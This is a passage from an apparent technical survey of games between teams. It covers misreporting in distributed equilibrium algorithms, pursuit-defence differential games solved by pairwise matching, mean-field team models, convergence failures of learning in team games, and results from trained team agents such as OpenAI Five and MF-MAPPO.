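The theory also requires each team's slopes to respond more strongly to its own strategy than to all its rivals' strategies combined. The four-firm market narrowly fails this test even when every firm acts alone. An extra unit of a firm's own output raises the slope of its cost by 3, and an extra unit from each of its three rivals raises it by 1, for a combined effect that is also 3. The market still has a unique equilibrium, and the method may well find it, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

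### Honest members

In all these algorithms, members are assumed to report truthfully and follow the rules. That is reasonable for machines with one owner, but members who would rather not cooperate, like the free riders in the contests described earlier, could easily misreport their slopes, because costs are private and nobody can check.

Suppose B always reports 20 more harm from A's output than it actually suffers. A then cuts its output far too much. The algorithm converges as smoothly as before, but to a point where A makes 2.5 units and B makes 22.5. B's profit rises from 562.5 to 815.6, while A's falls to 115.6 and the team's total drops from 1,125 to 931. A sees only that its tracker has reached zero, as it would at the true equilibrium.

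## Conflicts that unfold over time

The factories in the previous section adjusted their outputs round by round, but the game they were playing stayed the same. In a chase or a battle, every move changes the situation that both sides face next. Models of such conflicts describe the situation at time $t$ by a state $x_t$, which lists everything that matters for the future, such as the position of every boat or the fish left in a lake. The dynamics are a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the actions $u^i_t$ of each team $i$:

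$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u^1_t, \dots, u^N_t).$$

Each team's cost accumulates over $T$ steps, with a final charge that depends on where things end up:

$$J_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_i(x_t, u^1_t, \dots, u^N_t) + g_i(x_T).$$

If time is continuous, an integral replaces the sum and the model is a differential game. A strategy is now a rule that assigns an action to every state at every time, so a team can react to what its rivals have done.

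The usual way to solve such problems is to work backwards. Suppose a patrol boat is 3 km from its station and has two hours to return. The penalty is $u^2$ for moving $u$ km in an hour and $d^2$ for ending $d$ km from the station. If $r$ km remain before the last hour, the boat should cover half of that distance, for a penalty of $r^2/4 + r^2/4 = r^2/2$. In the first hour, the boat should therefore minimise $u^2 + (3-u)^2/2$, which gives $u = 1$. It covers 1 km in each hour and stops 1 km short, for a total penalty of 3. With an opponent, the procedure is the same, except that each step is a small game instead of a single decision.

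Agreements within a team can also become harder to keep over time. Suppose one teammate does work in the first year that costs 6, and each of the two receives 10 in the second year. They agree to share the net gain of 14 equally, so the idle teammate owes the other 3. Once the work is finished, the idle teammate may want to renegotiate, because the second-year payoffs are already equal. Paying the 3 in the first year avoids the problem. An agreement is time-consistent if the players would still accept it at every later stage. Petrosyan and Yeung (2018), in *The two level cooperation in a class of N-person differential games*, study this property when players cooperate within their teams and the teams also cooperate with each other. In their model, players can transfer payoffs within a team but not between teams.

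### Pursuit and defence

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of differential games at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. The typical case is a pursuer chasing an evader. In one of his problems, a defender guards a target. Suppose an attacker wants to reach a 10 km pipeline in open water, and a defender with the same top speed wants to intercept the attacker. Contact counts as capture.

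If part of the pipeline is closer to the attacker than to the defender, the attacker can head straight there and arrive first. Otherwise, the defender can mirror each of the attacker's movements across the line of points equally far from both boats. This keeps the line where it is, and the attacker cannot cross it without meeting the defender. Because the pipeline is straight, the defender can protect all of it exactly when the defender is at least as close as the attacker to both ends.

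This solution depends on equal speeds and open water. With obstacles or unequal speeds, analysts usually need a computer to find which starting positions each side can win from. They solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, the continuous version of working backwards through a game, on a grid of positions. A one-on-one game in the plane has four coordinates. In *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes*, Chen, Zhou and Tomlin (2016) used 45 grid points for each coordinate, or about 4 million in total, and the calculation took about 30 minutes on a laptop. A three-on-three game has twelve coordinates, so with the same 45 points per coordinate it would need about $7 \times 10^{19}$ grid points and, at the same speed, roughly a billion years.

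Chen and colleagues instead solve every one-on-one game and combine the results. Suppose three defenders face three attackers at the pipeline, at these distances in kilometres:

| Boat | To the west end | To the east end | Attackers it can stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 and 2 |
| Defender 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Defender 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Attacker 1 | 9 | 9 | |
| Attacker 2 | 7 | 6 | |
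| Attacker 3 | 4 | 12 | |

The next step is to link each defender to every attacker it can stop, then find the largest set of linked pairs in which no boat appears twice. This set is called a maximum matching, and fast algorithms exist for finding it. Here, defender 2 takes attacker 1, defender 1 takes attacker 2, and defender 3 takes attacker 3, so no attacker gets through. If defender 1 went after attacker 1 instead, defender 2 would have nobody to stop and attacker 2 could reach the pipeline.

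If the matching has $m$ pairs, the defenders can stop at least $m$ attackers whatever the attackers do, since each paired defender only has to win a one-on-one game. The defenders can recompute the matching as the boats move. The number of pairs never falls as long as each paired defender keeps playing a winning strategy, and it can rise if the attackers make mistakes. In a simulated four-on-four game, the attackers took the shortest routes to the target instead of the best ones, and the guarantee rose from three stopped attackers to all four.

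The guarantee is safe but can be far too pessimistic, because defenders may be able to do together what none of them can do alone. Suppose a single attacker is 8 km from both ends of the pipeline, and there is a defender at each end. Neither defender can stop the attacker alone, because the attacker can reach the far end after 8 km while the defender needs 10. The matching therefore has no pairs, and there is no guarantee that the attacker will be stopped. But the defenders can stop the attacker if each guards the nearer half, because each is 0 and 5 km from the ends of its half, while the attacker is 8 and about 6.2 km from them. The matching also gives each defender only one attacker, so it doesn't account for a defender who could catch one and then return for another.

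Chen and colleagues also give a quicker method for the one-on-one games, in which the defender heads for a path that shields the target and then blocks the attacker along it. The method can miss some of the defender's wins, because a defender might win without holding such a path. In another four-on-four example, the quick method guaranteed that at most one attacker would get through, whereas the full one-on-one solution guaranteed that none would. With 30 candidate paths, the quick method took under five seconds for each attacker position and found more than 95% of the winning area it found with 937 paths.

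### Replacing a crowd by its average

Pairing does not help when each side has thousands of members and everyone affects everyone else a little. A mean-field model replaces the individuals with their distribution, meaning the share of the team in each state. If 100 agents can each be in one of 10 places, there are $10^{100}$ combinations of individual positions, but the distribution consists of 10 shares. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the computation needed to solve a mean-field model does not depend on the size of the population.

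If every member is selfish and too small to affect the distribution, the model is a mean-field game. If one planner chooses for everyone, it is mean-field control. Models of conflict between large teams combine the two by giving each team a planner and having the planners play a game against each other.

#### Several teams with quadratic costs

The model in the 2024 paper by uz Zaman, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Independent RL for Cooperative-Competitive Agents*, has any number of teams, linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Each member's next state depends on their current state and action, the team's averages, actions that other teams direct at them, and random shocks. If each state is a single number and we leave out the actions directed at other teams, the cost of a team with $M$ members is the expected value of

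$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\Big[q\,(x_{j,t}-\bar x_t)^2+\bar q\,\bar x_t^2+r\,(u_{j,t}-\bar u_t)^2+\bar r\,\bar u_t^2\Big],$$

plus similar terms for the final state. Bars mark team averages. The first term penalises members for straying from the team, the second penalises the whole team for being away from its goal at zero, and the last two are the cost of effort.

Deviations from the average and the average itself evolve separately, so the game splits into two smaller ones. In equilibrium, a member's action is

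$$u_{j,t} = -K_t\,(x_{j,t}-\bar x_t) - \bar K_t\,\bar x_t,$$

where the team calculates $K_t$ and $\bar K_t$ by working backwards. Suppose there is one step left, effort costs 1 per unit squared, and the final cost has a weight of 1 on deviations and 3 on the average. Then $K = 1/2$ and $\bar K = 3/4$. If the team's average is 8 and one member is at 12, that member moves 2 to get closer to the team and 6 along with it, and ends at 4. The average falls to 2. A member needs to know only their own state and the averages.

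These formulas are exact for infinitely large teams. If finite teams use them, no team can gain more than a fixed multiple of $1/M$ by switching to another strategy, where $M$ is now the size of the smallest team. Earlier work on selfish populations gave a weaker bound, proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

The model has less conflict than its description suggests. A team can push a rival's members off course, but doing so adds to its cost. The rest of its cost depends only on its own members' states, which its rivals' states do not affect. It therefore gains nothing by pushing, and in equilibrium each team solves its own problem. The equations for $K_t$ and $\bar K_t$ would also cover conflicts in which a team's cost depends on its rivals' states. *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* (2025) sets out a more general model without the linear and quadratic restrictions, but does not prove that its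 solutions are nearly optimal for finite teams.

The teams can also learn their strategies without knowing the formulas. Starting with the last time step, each team makes small random changes to its $K$ and $\bar K$ for that step, observes how its cost responds, and adjusts them to lower the cost. When the values have settled, the teams fix them and move one step back. The order matters. For example, the patrol boat's best rule is to cover 1/3 of the distance in the first hour and 1/2 of the rest in the second. The cost is not a convex function of both fractions together, because they multiply each other, but with the second fraction fixed, it is a simple quadratic in the first.

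uz Zaman and colleagues prove that the learning converges at a linear rate if effort is expensive enough compared with its effect on the state. The required cost grows with the square root of the number of rival teams. In a test with two teams of 1,000 members and two time steps, the backward method converged, while a version that adjusted all the steps together was slow and erratic.

#### Two opposed teams

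*Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams* (Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras, 2023) analyzes a zero-sum conflict between two large teams by giving each team an imaginary coordinator, like the one for the card game. The coordinator knows how the members of both teams are distributed and gives its whole team one rule, such as "if you are at the north gate, stay with probability 0.7".

In an ordinary mean-field game, players can calculate in advance how the distribution of players' states will evolve and ignore later observations of it, because no single player's deviation changes it. In a game between teams, an opposing team can change its distribution by deviating as a whole, so strategies must respond to the distributions as they develop.

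Guan and colleagues prove that a team that follows its coordinator guarantees itself nearly as much as it could with any strategy, even if its opponents act individually. The shortfall is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller team. It arises because the coordinator's single rule cannot assign different jobs to members in the same place. In one example, Blue's members are all at one node, and as close as possible to $1/\sqrt2$ of them, or 70.7%, must stay there. The further they are from this share, the more easily Red's agents get past. If each of three Blue agents stays with probability 0.707, the number that stay varies widely, and a Red agent gets past with probability 0.518. If two agents are told to stay and the third to move, the share is 2/3 and the probability is only 0.016. With 100 agents, the probability under the common rule falls to about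 0.02, because the individual random choices average out.

However, an equilibrium may not exist even when the teams are large. In another example, Blue tries to have as many members as possible at a certain node after two steps, and Red's distribution affects how easily Blue's members move. Blue can guarantee a share of 0.5298 if it commits first and 0.5384 if Red does. Because these values differ, no pair of coordinator strategies is an equilibrium. Guan and colleagues prove that the two values are equal if agents' movements do not depend on the distributions and the payoff is concave in Blue's distribution and convex in Red's.

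#### Cooperators among selfish players

Large populations seldom divide neatly into teams. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) studies a population in which one group acts as a team and everyone else is selfish. The motivation is the tragedy of the commons. In a mean-field game, no single fishing boat noticeably affects the stock, so all the boats overfish. Yet many real fisheries have avoided this outcome without a central planner.

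In a single-period example with a mix of selfish and cooperating boats, a boat that puts in effort $a$ earns $a(66 - \bar a) - a^2/2$, where $\bar a$ is the average effort of all boats. Earnings fall as $\bar a$ rises because heavy fishing leaves less for everyone. A selfish boat takes $\bar a$ as given. The cooperators choose a common effort that maximises their group's average earnings, taking into account how it changes $\bar a$.

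| Population | Selfish effort | Cooperative effort | Selfish earnings | Cooperative earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 33 | – | 544.5 | – |
| Half and half | 36 | 24 | 648 | 576 |
| All cooperative | – | 22 | – | 726 |

When half of the boats cooperate, the selfish boats fish more than before and gain the most, like firms outside a merger. The cooperators still do better than if everyone were selfish. In Dayanıklı and Laurière's model, the cooperators know that the others are selfish and plan accordingly, but in an earlier model they followed the plan that would be best if everybody cooperated. Here, cooperators following that plan would choose an effort of 22 and earn about 565 instead of 576.

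In Dayanıklı and Laurière's full model, the stock regrows and the boats' efforts change over time. They prove that the mean-field solution is approximately an equilibrium when both groups are large enough. In another version, each individual is partly selfish and partly altruistic.

### Learning by repeated play

Many researchers hope that players will find an equilibrium by playing repeatedly and adjusting their strategies to do better. Whether this works depends on how many of the sides are teams.

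#### A team against one opponent

An adversarial team Markov game has a finite number of states. In each state, the members of a team and a single opponent choose actions, the team loses what the opponent gains, and the actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Payoffs in later rounds count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per round. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, gave the first algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of such games in polynomial time:

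1. The opponent plays the best response to the team's current strategies.
2. Each team member separately takes a small step in the direction that lowers the team's loss.
3. After many rounds, the algorithm picks one of the team's past strategies at random. With a few repetitions, this is very likely to find one close to a point where small changes no longer help.
4. A linear program then finds a strategy for the opponent that leaves no team member with a reason to switch.

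The last step is necessary because, as in the matching game, the opponent's best response is often not part of an equilibrium.

The running time depends on the sum of the members' numbers of actions instead of their product. For ten members with ten actions each, that is 100 instead of ten billion. The members need no shared coin or communication while they learn. The equilibrium need not be the best one for the team, and the number of rounds needed for the guarantee is far from practical. In a game with two states, two teammates and an opponent with two actions each, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error parameter of 0.1, it is about $10^{24}$, even with the remaining constant in the formula at its lowest value, 1. Learning may well succeed much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

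#### Two against two

When both sides are teams, natural learning rules can fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2021) prove this in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, using a two-against-two variant of matching pennies. If the two players on one team make the same choice and the two on the other team don't, the first team wins less than 1, say 1/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, all four players toss fair coins.

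Suppose each player shifts their probability of heads in the direction that raises their payoff, by 0.1 times the slope. Let $s$ be the amount by which both members of A exceed a probability of 1/2, and $t$ the amount for both members of B. After one round, these become

$$s' = 1.1\,s + 0.2\,t, \qquad t' = 1.1\,t - 0.2\,s.$$

The terms with 0.2 arise because A wants to match B and B wants to avoid matching A, so the teams chase each other in circles. The factor of 1.1 comes from within the teams. If one teammate leans towards heads, the other gains by leaning the same way, and each encourages the other. Together they give

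$$s'^2 + t'^2 = 1.25\,(s^2+t^2),$$

so the players spiral away from the equilibrium by about 12% per round. If A's members start with a probability of 51% and B's with 50%, the players reach the limits of their probabilities in about 35 rounds.

In games with one player on each side, some learning rules avoid such circles by anticipating the opponent's next move. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that in the team game, three rules of this kind, like the simple rule above, have zero probability of converging from a random starting point if the steps are small enough. Average play approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in simulations of a slightly different team game, it settled at points that were not equilibria.

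Kalogiannis and colleagues then repaired the simple rule with an idea from control engineering. Each player keeps a slowly changing average of their past strategies, and an added force pulls their current strategy towards it. In the example above, the pull can have any strength between 1 and 5, provided the steps are small and the average moves slowly. The pull counteracts the mutual encouragement between teammates but vanishes at the equilibrium, where the strategy equals its average. Convergence is guaranteed only if the players start close to the equilibrium. In other games, finding a suitable pull may require knowing the equilibrium in advance. This is consistent with two-against-two games being computationally hard in general.

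### Teams of trained agents

Researchers who train agents for complex games usually give up such guarantees and judge the agents by their results. The best-known early successes came in 2019. DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents, playing with and against each other, at Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. The system matched agents of similar skill so that games were neither too hard nor too easy. The goal was to win, but each agent also learned how much to reward itself for events such as picking up a flag. In a tournament, the agents had a higher win rate than the human players.

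OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It won over 99% of the more than 7,000 games that it then played against the public. Each agent's reward was a mixture of its own and the team's:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho,$$

where $\rho_i$ is what agent $i$ earned, $\bar\rho$ is the team's average and $\tau$ is a weight that the developers called "team spirit". If one agent earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, a $\tau$ of 0 leaves the whole reward with the agent that earned it, and a $\tau$ of 1 gives each agent 2. The developers raised $\tau$ during training, so that agents first learned from the clear results of their own actions and later worked for the team. The agents played about 80% of their training games against the current version of themselves and the rest against older versions, which discouraged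 them from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies.

For much larger teams, *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with the coordinator's approach. In its method, MF-MAPPO, all members of a team share one neural network, which chooses each member's action from that member's position and the distributions of both teams. A second network estimates how well the team is doing from the distributions alone, so neither network grows with the number of agents.

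The first test of MF-MAPPO was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each team spreads its members over the three moves. The exact value of the game from the chosen starting point is $-1/3$, and MF-MAPPO reached $-0.331$ after just over two hours of training. An earlier method for large competing teams had not converged after 60 hours.

In the main test, two teams of 100 agents fought on a grid. Blue tried to reach certain squares, and Red tried to stop it. An agent was more likely to be put out of action the more its side was outnumbered on its square. The table shows Blue's score, which rises with the share of its agents on the target squares. The other three methods are adaptations of standard ones.

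| Red's training method | Blue: MF-IPPO | Blue: MAPPO-PS | Blue: MAPPO-CC | Blue: MF-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-IPPO | 61.5 | 73.9 | 70.6 | 86.3 |
| MAPPO-PS | 55.8 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 86.2 |
| MAPPO-CC | 51.6 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 82.6 |
| MF-MAPPO | 36.1 | 54.4 | 62.0 | 76.3 |

MF-MAPPO was the best attacker against every defender and the best defender against every attacker. On a larger grid, Blue learned to feint towards one target before turning to another, and Red learned to divide its force and send reinforcements. No one programmed these roles. All members of a team followed the same rule, but they took on different roles because the rule gave different instructions in different places.

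These scores compare MF-MAPPO only with the other methods in the test. Jeloka and colleagues did not train a new opponent specifically to beat the finished teams, so the scores do not show how much such an opponent could gain.

Real armies rarely know exactly how their enemy is distributed, so Jeloka and colleagues also tested teams whose members saw only nearby squares and exchanged estimates with their neighbours. The loss compared with full information was 4.56 with three rounds of messages per move, 4.97 with five and 4.53 with twelve. The margins of error overlap widely, so it is unclear from this test whether more messages improve the result. The margin of error narrowed by almost half between three rounds and twelve, which suggests that the teams became more consistent.
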